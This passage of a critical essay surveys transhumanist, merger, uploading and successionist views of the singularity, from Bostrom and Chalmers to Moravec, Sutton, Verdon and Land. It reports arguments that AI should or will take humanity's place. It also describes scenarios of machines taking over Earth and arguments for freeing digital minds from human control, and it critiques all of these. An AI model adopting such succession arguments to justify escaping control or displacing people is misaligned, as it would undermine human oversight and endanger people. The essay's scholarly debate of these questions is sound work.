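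His conditions for keeping one's identity suit a slow improvement like the one he asks readers to imagine, in which they celebrate a 170th birthday after inventing new art forms. They suit Kurzweil's forecast much less well. If intelligence grows a millionfold by 2045, the change will take about two decades, and competition may push people into steps they would not freely choose. A person's old memories could all survive yet make up only a tiny part of the resulting mind. Children can also learn what to expect from adults who have already grown up, whereas the first posthumans would have nobody to ask.

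### Dignity, and the fear of posthumans

A change that benefits the people who undergo it might still degrade them or endanger everyone else. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers both fears, arguing against writers Bostrom calls bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to modify human nature.

The bioethicist Leon Kass holds that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanize him, and that turning him into more than a man might too. Kass expects mastery over human nature to end in the drugged contentment of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that cancer, dementia and the capacity for genocide are also natural. He adds that the rulers in the novel deliberately stunt their subjects' minds, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

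Bostrom then distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right of every person to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character, which some people have more of than others. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama is concerned with moral status, which he grounds in an essential human quality he calls Factor X. On Bostrom's reading, Fukuyama fears that infants, disabled people or the unenhanced may lose some of this status if society admits enhanced persons. Bostrom answers that respect is not in fixed supply. Western societies came to grant full status to men without property, women and non-white people, and he sees no reason why including posthumans should lower anyone else's. He writes that modern people might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they have not lost their moral status.

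Bostrom argues that posthumans could have as much excellence of character as humans, or more. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticizes a related discussion in which he draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. It objects that Bostrom leaves out Kolnai's uncertainty and does not address the many passages in which Kolnai warns against just such a posthuman world.

Jürgen Habermas worries that people who know that someone else programmed their genes may feel less free and less equal to others. Bostrom answers that they would have as much choice as if chance had picked the genes, and more if the changes gave them wider abilities. He recalls that critics in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilization.

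The fear of violence is more relevant to the singularity. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warned that posthumans might see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. Bostrom replies that laws and institutions already protect weaker people from stronger ones. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could in principle band together and kill the rest, but they don't. He also expects a continuous range of enhancement, with no sharp line dividing people into two sides.

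That reply works for modest differences in ability, but Bostrom makes an exception for a being or small group capable enough to take over the planet. He thinks anyone who wants to create one must first make a strong case that it would have humane inclinations. Singularity forecasts are mostly about such beings, so his general optimism about living with posthumans does not extend to them.

### Merging to avoid a conflict

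Fear of superhuman AI can be a reason to become more like it. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman assumes that such AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He argues that if humans and machines are then two species that both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict because only one can succeed. A merger would put them on the same team, so he considers it "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Humans would then fade into a side branch of evolution.

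Altman defines merging broadly enough to include both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thinks it has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He also writes that he had become addicted to the internet and had to work hard to resist it, which sounds more like losing control to machines than sharing it with them. According to The Nation (2026), he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The magazine contrasts that statement with the 2017 post, and Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* treats the merger itself as the disappearance of humanity.

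Musk argues for brain interfaces on similar grounds. When he presented Neuralink's work in July 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link to the brain would let them go along for the ride. He blames the narrow channel between person and machine, since people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly through their thumbs. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from Hyperdimensional, also holds that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines faster.

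In his reply to Altman's post, the software executive Alex Hudson objected that the merger "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them" (Hudson 2017). Belonging to the same species also doesn't guarantee peace, since humans have fought one another for dominance throughout their history. Altman partly recognizes this, because he wants a team whose members all care about one another's well-being. But an AI that cared about human well-being would be safe without a merger, and merging with one that didn't would bring the conflict inside the team. If only some people merged, the rest would face the enhanced humans as well as the machines.

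### Would an enhanced human keep pace?

Even if the machines do bring people along, the merged person will still have a slow biological part. Kurzweil writes that the basic operations of neurons are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits, and that by the end of this century the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human part. In *Reinventing humanity*, he repeats Moravec's remark that people who only improve their biology will always be "second-class robots". A merged mind that has to pass every decision through its biological part will fall behind a machine without one, but if the decisions bypass that part, it has no control over them.

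Current brain interfaces are far from testing this. Neuralink's first trial participant, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed below the shoulders. He received an implant with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024 and moves a computer cursor by intending to move it. The company measured his control at 8 bits per second (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. In January 2026 it said 21 people had enrolled in its trials.

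Implants that decode speech have also improved. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with motor neurone disease whose speech few people could understand. The system read signals from 256 electrodes as he tried to talk and turned them into text, getting about 97 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. He conversed at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of normal speed.

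These devices read the brain's commands to muscles. Kurzweil's merger also requires sending finished thoughts from the cloud into the brain, and results in that direction are much more basic. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, stimulated a paralysed man's brain so that he could feel when a robotic hand touched something. This roughly halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects, but it supplied a sense of touch, and nobody has yet sent an idea into a brain. All three projects restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none has given a healthy person a mental ability beyond the normal range.

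Better electrodes may not remove the limit Musk has in mind. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second in tasks ranging from typing to playing video games, although their senses gather around a billion bits per second. They place the bottleneck inside the brain and predict that Musk's interface would convey his thoughts at about the same rate as a telephone. Their estimate comes from behaviour, so it could miss brain activity that never reaches the muscles, but if it is close to right, most of a faster interface's capacity would go unused.

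A defender of merging could answer that the human part does not need to be fast. A company's board directs thousands of employees without doing their work, and people might likewise set the goals of a much faster artificial part. They would stay in control as long as the artificial part followed their instructions. But control of a separate AI depends on the same condition, and an implant does not guarantee it. Anyone who wants to think as fast as the artificial part, rather than direct it, would eventually have to replace the biological part too.

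### Does the person survive?

Mind uploading would replace the whole brain, and its appeal depends on whether the result would still be the same person. The question arises even for partial mergers. A Nautilus review of Kurzweil's 2024 book asks who someone is if part of their identity is stored in the cloud and can return in a newly made body after a fatal accident. Kurzweil answers such questions as a "patternist". He writes that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks while their pattern continues, and he considers the pattern to be what is real.

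In *Mind Children*, Moravec tries to make this view believable by describing a gradual transfer from brain to simulation. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It scans the outermost layer of brain tissue and writes a program that simulates the neurons there. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the patient notices no difference. The surgeon then connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue, and moves to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon disconnects the old body, and the patient wakes in a new one.

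In his 2010 paper, Chalmers built a more careful argument on gradual replacement, beginning with consciousness. Suppose each artificial part does exactly what the old neurons did, so that the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished all at once, a single replacement would have to end a full inner life, which seems arbitrary. If it faded, at some stage a patient with hardly any experience left would still sincerely report bright colours and sharp pains, even though no part of the system was malfunctioning. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that consciousness stays throughout.

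He then turns to identity, using a case in which doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with digital parts every month. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month, since he stays conscious and remembers the month before. If he survives each step, he survives them all, so the fully digital being that exists after a hundred months is Dave.

Chalmers also sets out the duplication objection to this view. A scanner that does not harm the brain could create a digital Dave while the biological Dave lives on. The digital one then looks like a copy, because the original still exists and the two can lead different lives. A scanner that destroyed the brain would create exactly the same digital being, and it is hard to see how killing the original could turn a copy into Dave.

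The gradual method can run into the same problem. A surgeon could save the removed tissue and reassemble it, as Thomas Hobbes imagined someone rebuilding the ship of Theseus from its discarded planks. Both the reassembled Dave and the digital Dave could then claim to be Dave. The monthly argument also resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, though removing all of them does. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely. The digital Dave would then be Dave only if no better candidate existed, so Dave's survival would depend on what happened to somebody else.

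Zimmer (2011) reports in *Brain Cuttings* that Chalmers recommended a cautious route, replacing neurons one by one while the patient stays conscious. He was also untroubled by the idea that people might die first and return as reconstructions. On what he called the Buddhist view, waking each morning is already a little like the start of a new person. He said that if this is good enough for ordinary survival, reconstruction is good enough too.

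Derek Parfit had given this thought its fullest defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the same memories and character. They cannot both be the original person, because they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concluded that the original person no longer exists, but that this is nothing like ordinary death, because both people have everything worth caring about in survival. In his view, what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, which usually preserve identity but can continue without it.

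Parfit's reply weakens the duplication objection, because someone who accepts it can admit that an upload is a copy and still regard uploading as about as good as surviving. But the reply also weakens the promise that draws people to uploading, because connectedness comes in degrees, and a mind that grows a millionfold or lives for ten thousand years may end up sharing very little with the person who was uploaded.

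The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would survive uploading. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that a person can't be only a pattern, because many computers could run the same pattern at once. She thinks survival also requires a continuous path through space and time, which a file sent to a computer does not follow. She is also unsure whether silicon chips can support consciousness. If they can't, each replacement in the parts of the brain that produce experience would remove some of it. The patient's testimony could not settle whether the person had survived, because an upload with the old memories would claim survival either way. Schneider's continuity argument applies most strongly to sudden uploading. Gradual replacement inside one skull does follow a continuous path, so her case against it depends mainly on her doubts about chips.

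Most philosophers with a view on the question are closer to Schneider than to Kurzweil. In David Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, and about 28 per cent thought that the person survives. Opinion was more evenly divided on a teleporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with about 40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival. The teleporter also makes a copy, so at least some of the extra pessimism about uploading probably comes from doubts about computers. The survey did not specify whether uploading takes a minute or many years, the difference Chalmers thought could matter most.

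## The successionist view: machines as heirs

Successionists hold that AI may or should take humanity's place, even if humans die out. They think of machines as humanity's children, or as the next stage of evolution. Few of their arguments require any particular person to survive the change, so someone who thinks uploading is a kind of death can still want machines to inherit the future.

Both supporters and critics often conflate three claims. The first is a forecast that AI will displace humans as the most powerful beings. The second is that nobody does wrong by building such successors or letting them take over. The third is that a world AI inherits would be better than one humans keep. A person can accept the forecast without the other two claims. In 2014 Musk posted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it was increasingly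 probable that they were. When he repeated the idea in April 2025, he left out the hope, so readers could no longer tell whether he was warning them or just describing what he expected.

### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children*, Moravec looks forward to a world in which humanity has been usurped by its "own artificial progeny". People inherit both genes, which build their bodies, and culture, which supplies much of what they know and is stored in brains, libraries and computers. So far culture has needed human beings to carry it. He argues that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job". Moravec calls this a genetic takeover, a term he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that life began with clay crystals and that organic genes later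 displaced them.

*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes how the handover might begin. In Moravec's scenario, robots that reason like humans arrive between 2030 and 2040, after three simpler generations. Fully automated companies then do all the work, and taxes on them fund a pension that people receive from birth. Humans stay in charge because only they can vote, and because they write laws directly into the companies' software. Moravec expects few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, since engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. The paper's abstract contains the phrase "worthy successor", which later became a slogan.

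Moravec did not expect humanity's retirement to last. In Charles Platt's *Wired* profile *Superhumanism* (1995), he imagined a company that goes out of business and leaves its research division running unsupervised in space. The machines there compete, improve and turn the surrounding matter into more machinery, until they want the Earth as well. He doubted that humanity would last long after that, but expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". The machines would be curious about their origins and would recreate human civilization in a simulation. He gave his projection a probability of at least 50 per cent.

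Platt's profile also reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, while Vinge said admiringly that Moravec put other technological optimists to shame.

Moravec refused to call this a demise. He told Platt that robots would continue humanity, and would no more make it extinct than a new generation of children makes the adults extinct. But children do not normally take over the planet and kill their parents. His own scenario also gives a reason to doubt that the machines would resemble humans. He expects them to keep many human priorities because humans wrote the first programs, but the machines that reach Earth have come through a runaway competition that favors whatever helps them compete.

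When Platt asked about people who don't want this future, Moravec answered that the market would offer robots, but nobody would have to buy one. He also said that progress is "inflicted on people" just as evolution is, and that they would get used to it. Refusing to buy a cleaning robot would not give a household any say over the machines that other people's bankrupt companies left in space.

He had a more practical argument that does not depend on kinship. Sooner or later an asteroid, a disease or a change in the sun will kill off biological humans, but minds that can live almost anywhere would survive. This is a good reason to want machine descendants as well as human ones, but it does not justify letting machines displace humans in the meantime.

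### Cosmists, and a quarrel at a birthday party

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who was trying to build artificial brains in China, expected the handover to cause a bitter political struggle. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he predicts that "species dominance" will be the main issue in global politics later this century. An artilect, or artificial intellect, is his word for a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He calls people who want to build artilects Cosmists and their opponents Terrans.

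De Garis's *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* describes the Cosmists' goal as a religion compatible with science, in which humanity's destiny is to create the next dominant species. The Terrans fear that artilects might one day regard humans as pests and exterminate them. De Garis leans towards the Cosmists, although he has warned that the dispute could end in a war that kills billions. The Cosmists do not want humans to die, but they accept the risk because they think creating godlike minds is worth it. Their position is therefore mainly a claim about what is good, together with a claim that they are entitled to risk everyone else's lives.

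Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, had a private version of this argument in July 2015, at a three-day party in Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). As Business Insider (2023) summarizes the story, Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed "pro-human", a remark also quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

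Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes Musk and Larry Page arguing at a birthday party in 2013, and both Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* and Fortune (2023) repeat that date. The two men may have argued more than once. Fortune adds that the real break came when Musk hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, for OpenAI.

The best-known statement of Page's view is a paraphrase by another guest, the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. None of these accounts is Page's own, and they do not quite agree. If humans merge with machines, they take part in the next step, which is closer to Kurzweil's hope than to replacement. In Tegmark's version, though,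 Page made all three claims and set no test for a digital mind to pass before people free it.

### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton is one of the most distinguished AI researchers to defend succession in public. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for the handover and not fear it. Clark (2023) points out in *Import AI 340* that the talk does not say machines will kill anyone. Sutton thought a careful transition could give humans a "comfortable retirement", much as Moravec had.

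In September 2025 he set out the argument for inevitability in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

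Countries can restrain a technology even though no government controls the whole world. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. AI would be harder to restrain because it could bring far more money and military power. But training the largest models takes advanced chips that only a few companies can make, so governments would have relatively few places to watch.

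Sutton himself argues against control of this kind. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he writes that people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralized cooperation. He made the same case in a 2025 keynote in Edmonton, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He would have little reason to campaign against coordination if it were impossible, and if his campaign can make a difference, the future depends partly on who wins that argument.

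**Understanding intelligence.** Succession does not require researchers to understand intelligence, though they may well come to understand it. Engineers already train large models without being able to fully explain what the models have learned. Understanding matters more to Sutton's enthusiasm for succession. He tells Patel that humans, animals and plants are "replicators", which can make copies of themselves without knowing how they work. He thinks AI begins an age of design, in which intelligent beings understand what they make and can change it deliberately. A superintelligence produced by training nobody understood would not fit that description.

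**Not stopping at the human level.** There is no obvious reason why human intelligence should be the limit. In Go, AlphaGo beat the best human players, and its successor AlphaZero was stronger still. Progress in general intelligence may be slower if returns shrink, as Thorstad argues, but the premise doesn't specify when machines will pass the human level. It does assume that nobody will decide to stop, so it depends on the claim that nobody can decide for everyone.

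The claim that power goes to the most intelligent rests mainly on humanity's position among the animals. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who questioned the implications of this claim at a 2023 conference in Toronto, as saying that there are "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This overlooks the many species that humans have hunted or crowded out of existence, including the dodo and the great auk. His point is stronger within human societies, where the most intelligent people seldom rule and power depends on property, law, numbers and loyalty. Which comparison fits AI better depends on how wide the gap in ability becomes and whether human institutions still bind the machines at that point.

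Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance. But if the more intelligent need not dominate, they can gain power without displacing anyone. His conclusion is also weaker than the word "succession" suggests, because he predicts that power will pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, and transhumanists want the second outcome. Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that machines will replace people.

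### From "will" to "should"

In his abstract, Sutton writes that people can see AI as an inevitable new stage in the universe's history, and concludes in the same sentence that they should then embrace it. If AI is inevitable, there is no point in trying to prevent it, and it makes sense to prepare for it. But death is also inevitable, and most people prepare for it without embracing it with the pride and sense of adventure that Sutton recommends towards AI.

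He gives Patel several further reasons. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so he thinks creating intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He calls the present state of the world "pretty bad" and considers humanity's record far from perfect. He also sees a kind of entitlement in one species on one planet insisting on controlling the future. He says that from "the point of view of the universe", the arrival of designed beings is the fourth great stage, after dust, stars and life.

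Patel accepts all four premises but not the optimism. He says that a Russian who was unhappy under the tsar in the early 1900s still had reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. This is a good answer to the complaint about the present, because a bad situation can get worse. The list of cosmic stages has a similar problem, since it orders events by time without showing whether the later ones are better. If designed machines one day destroyed everything of interest and then broke down, that would still count as a fifth stage on the list.

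Sutton's argument relies less on kinship than Moravec's did. He says people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replies that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand them power for that reason. If kinship is a choice, it can't be evidence that the successors will behave well.

Sutton's most important condition in the interview is that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". But many people would refuse to be succeeded, and if succession is inevitable, it will be imposed on them anyway. He could answer that people may consent to each small step without consenting to the whole, but that is also how people end up with results that none of them chose.

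Sutton also has a separate argument for permitting succession. Rifat reports that Sutton thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that some should be more like citizens than tools, with exceptions for systems such as self-driving cars. Whether machines can have a claim to freedom depends on questions about consciousness and moral status discussed in later sections. Even if they do, that claim would not justify succession, because new citizens share a country with the people already there rather than replacing them.

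### Verdon, Land and the appeal to physics

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google, tries to use the laws of nature to justify welcoming machines as heirs. Under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology and markets to advance as fast as possible. In his founding notes of 2022, he writes that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has no particular allegiance to biology as the material for intelligence and life.

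The central passage, which Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), relies on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. England proposed that when an outside energy source such as sunlight keeps driving a group of molecules, they tend to rearrange in ways that absorb more of the energy and release it as heat. He suggested this might help explain how lifelike order arises from ordinary matter. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. He sees intelligence and markets as later products of the same process, which e/acc aims to speed up.

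The exponential comes from a result called the Crooks relation. In a simple case, a system follows some path and releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T. The path and its exact reversal then have probabilities in the ratio

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as probable as the reverse.

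This explains why processes that release a lot of heat rarely undo themselves. But the formula compares a process with its reversal, while Verdon needs to compare different futures with one another. Dry firewood would release a lot of heat if it burned, yet it can sit in a shed for years because nothing has lit it. Which of two futures is more probable also depends on how easily each can begin. England's analysis includes such factors, so it does not fully support the slogan that the universe favours whatever dissipates most.

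The theory of life's origin is also contested. England and his colleagues have found the predicted behaviour in some computer simulations of reacting chemicals, but nobody has shown that it produced the first living things. In 2014 Eugene Shakhnovich, a chemist at Harvard, told *Quanta* magazine that the ideas were promising but extremely speculative when applied to life. In other accounts, life began with particular molecules that copied themselves imperfectly and evolved by natural selection. If one of those is right, Verdon loses the single physical principle that is supposed to connect cells, companies and computers. He could still argue that competition rewards systems that use energy well, but that argument is familiar from economics and biology and gives e/acc no special authority.

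Even if the physics were right, people who can choose whether to speed the process up would still need a reason to do so. A law of nature holds without their help, and nobody thinks a forest fire has a duty to spread because it turns free energy into entropy. Verdon's actual reason is that he values the growth and spread of intelligence. That is an intelligible thing to value, but it does not follow from thermodynamics.

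The British philosopher Nick Land, whose writing in the 1990s gave accelerationism much of its vocabulary, promised humans nothing. He described capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources, and wrote in *Meltdown* (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Unlike Moravec, he did not console readers by presenting the machines as humanity's descendants.

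Land later argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete any intelligence with another goal, and that self-improvement is therefore the only goal that will survive. The usual reply is that self-improvement is useful for almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would also try to become more intelligent so that it could make more of them. Even if Land were right about which machines would prevail, their success would not make them good.

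### What would make a successor worthy?

Kulveit complains that successionists often avoid the hard questions, such as what would make AIs morally valuable, who has the right to decide, and what should happen if current humans refuse. Dan Faggella, who runs a podcast on AI and what comes after humanity, addresses at least the first. According to the notes for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode featuring Sutton, the podcast aims to ask how people should define and create a "worthy successor". Faggella means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

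In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on AI as humanity's successor in a San Francisco mansion, which the journalist Kylie Robison described in *Wired*. About a hundred people came, including AI researchers and philosophers. Faggella argued that a successor should be conscious and able to keep developing new kinds of experience and value, because most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered. He also called the current race to build general AI reckless. Another speaker, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson, warned that people who build AI without understanding consciousness may enslave a system that can suffer or trust one that is incapable of suffering.

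These conditions make the view much more defensible, because successors without experiences could not enjoy what they inherited. But the conditions also make it harder to endorse any actual handover, since there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. Someone who takes Faggella's standard seriously therefore has reason to slow down, as Faggella recognizes. Verdon, by contrast, wants to speed up, and Land sets no such standard.

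| Holder | Will succession happen? | What would make it good | Condition on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Probably | Machines carry on human culture and survive disasters | Descent from human culture |
| De Garis's Cosmists | If they defeat the Terrans | Humanity fulfils its destiny by creating a higher species | Godlike intelligence |
| Page, as others report him | Yes, if nobody restrains digital minds | It is the next step in cosmic evolution | None reported |
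| Sutton | Inevitably, though perhaps to augmented humans | It begins an age of design | None on the machines, but change should be voluntary |
| Faggella | Sooner or later | The successor can find value that humans cannot | Consciousness and continued growth |
| Verdon | Physics favours it | Intelligence grows and spreads | Greater capture and use of energy |
| Land | It has already begun | Intelligence improves itself | None |

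A related but more cautious view concerns who should make decisions and takes no position on who survives. An essay from Forethought argues that during an intelligence explosion, people should hand off the hardest choices to AIs that are good at philosophical reflection, because such AIs would be more likely to get important moral questions right and less likely to cause moral catastrophes. It responds to the concern that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. The argument depends on the AIs being better than people at moral questions, and people would have to judge this using the abilities they were about to stop relying on.

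The economist Robin Hanson has perhaps the best reply to people horrified by the idea of machine heirs. Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* introduces his suggestion that people think of AIs as their descendants. Hanson has long argued that human values will drift even if nobody builds a superintelligence. A medieval peasant would find much of modern life abhorrent, and people a thousand years from now may hold values that would shock anyone alive today. Biological descendants may therefore be almost as strange as AI ones, and opponents of succession can't assume that keeping humans in charge would preserve what they now care about.

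Hanson's reply shows that biological descent guarantees less than people tend to think, but not that all change is equal. Each human generation grows up among the one before, with similar bodies and emotions, and the old can argue with the young while the change is happening. An abrupt transfer to machines might preserve none of this continuity. Patel makes a modest version of the point when he compares AI with children. Good parents do not plan their children's careers, but they try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

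Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting on the more ambitious claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Hanson's argument and Faggella's standard support the first claim but give little support to the second. Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery.

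### How common is the view?

No published survey appears to have measured how many AI researchers would welcome or accept succession. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Because the question was about likelihood, the answers do not distinguish researchers who dreaded that outcome from those who did not mind it.

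The remaining evidence is testimony. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience of AI safety researchers, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, that some people argue for getting rid of humans altogether. He disagreed, and suggested they could take a vote on it. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, retells a researcher's story of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The host expected people to upload themselves instead, so his remark is not clearly about replacing humans.

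In an essay for *The Wall Street Journal*, David A. Price called believers the "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and judged their position to be niche but with influential supporters. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces his assessment. Reports of the essay can blur the difference between hoping for humanity's end and accepting it. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* attributes the hope to these figures in its headline, but the article describes some of them as "pretty okay with" humanity's replacement. By May 2026 the view had drawn enough attention that Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* called for a new humanism to oppose it. Price's assessment fits the named supporters, but these sources don't show what percentage of people hold the view, and nobody knows how many others agree in private.

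### Why the idea spreads

In his essay, Kulveit asks why belief in succession spreads and sets aside whether succession would be good. He thinks that people who build AI feel a tension between wanting to see themselves as good and working to make AI more capable, when most of them know the arguments that superhuman AI could be disastrous. People further from the work also have reasons for discomfort, including grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, a wish to be on the winning side, and a habit of assuming that technical progress is good. A story in which the builders are heroes, the outcome is inevitable and the future is bright would relieve all of this discomfort.

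Such a story can arise without a single inventor, because people recombine existing ideas and repeat the combinations that relieve the most tension. Kulveit sorts these ideas into four groups: contempt for humanity, claims that AIs deserve moral status, claims that history has a fixed direction, and a celebration of power that he traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. He adds that chatbots may now spread some of these ideas, since users may protect a chatbot that convinces them it is conscious.

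His collection is broader than the view he wants to explain. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as an example of the fourth group, but Andreessen insists in his manifesto that humans are and always will be the masters of technology. A consistent successionist would reject that claim.

Kulveit calls successionism "both false and dangerous", but his account of how it spreads gives no evidence that it is false, since people can believe true things for bad reasons. If he is right that AI builders would come to believe in succession whether or not it was good, the fact that some of them do believe in it gives outsiders little reason to think it is good. His account does not affect the strength of Sutton's or Faggella's arguments.

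Kulveit offers no data to support his account. He says the tension grows as AI advances and is greatest among people close to its development. The belief might therefore be most common among them, but nobody can check this without surveys. Moravec, however, had worked out his version of the belief by 1988, when robots could barely cross a room and few of his colleagues expected to live through a takeover. He might still have had a personal motive. Platt wondered which had come first, Moravec's wish to be more than human or his proof that it was a good idea. Moravec joked that his endorphin levels might have been misadjusted early in life.

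The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. People who warn of catastrophe may also enjoy feeling like heroes who hold an important secret. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about how beliefs in doom spread. If explaining the psychological appeal of successionism were enough to refute it, the same kind of explanation would also refute the fear of AI.

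## The alignment view: human values should steer the outcome

The alignment view holds that whatever follows humanity will be good only if human values shape it, and that intelligence alone will not supply those values. Yudkowsky, who has done as much as almost anyone to spread the fear of AI, came to this view after starting close to the successionists. He had expected a superintelligence to be moral simply because it was intelligent. People who hold the alignment view usually accept the forecast of superhuman machines, and many would be glad to have posthuman descendants. They disagree with Sutton, who opposes holding AI to human aims.

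### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a teenager, Yudkowsky found the idea of the singularity in Vinge's *True Names*, which he had borrowed from a library. In a 1998 email, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled realising at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, at 17, he published "Staring into the Singularity". His announcement of the essay, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), gave "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an "Interim Meaning Of Life".

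The following year he tried to prove that building a superintelligence was right, whatever the truth about morality. He reconstructs the proof in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good, so building the machine is no worse than doing anything else. If life has a meaning, humans have failed to agree on it for thousands of years, and they need a superintelligence to find it. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and D the amount by which building the machine is better than not building it in that case. Then

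expected advantage of building = p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = p × D.

However small p is, whether building the machine is a good idea depends only on D. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the machine might kill everyone was either claiming that killing everyone was right or admitting that nothing was right.

The proof works only if D is positive, which requires the machine both to discover what is right and to act on it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had pictured "should" as a kind of essence that would compel any mind that grasped it. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind was also what people mean by "right". In *Could Anything Be Right?* he writes that a superintelligence would need some procedure for finding out what is right, and that he had avoided asking where it would get one if no programmer supplied it. The proof also leaves out the possibility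 that things matter to people without mattering to every possible mind, in which case D could be enormously negative.

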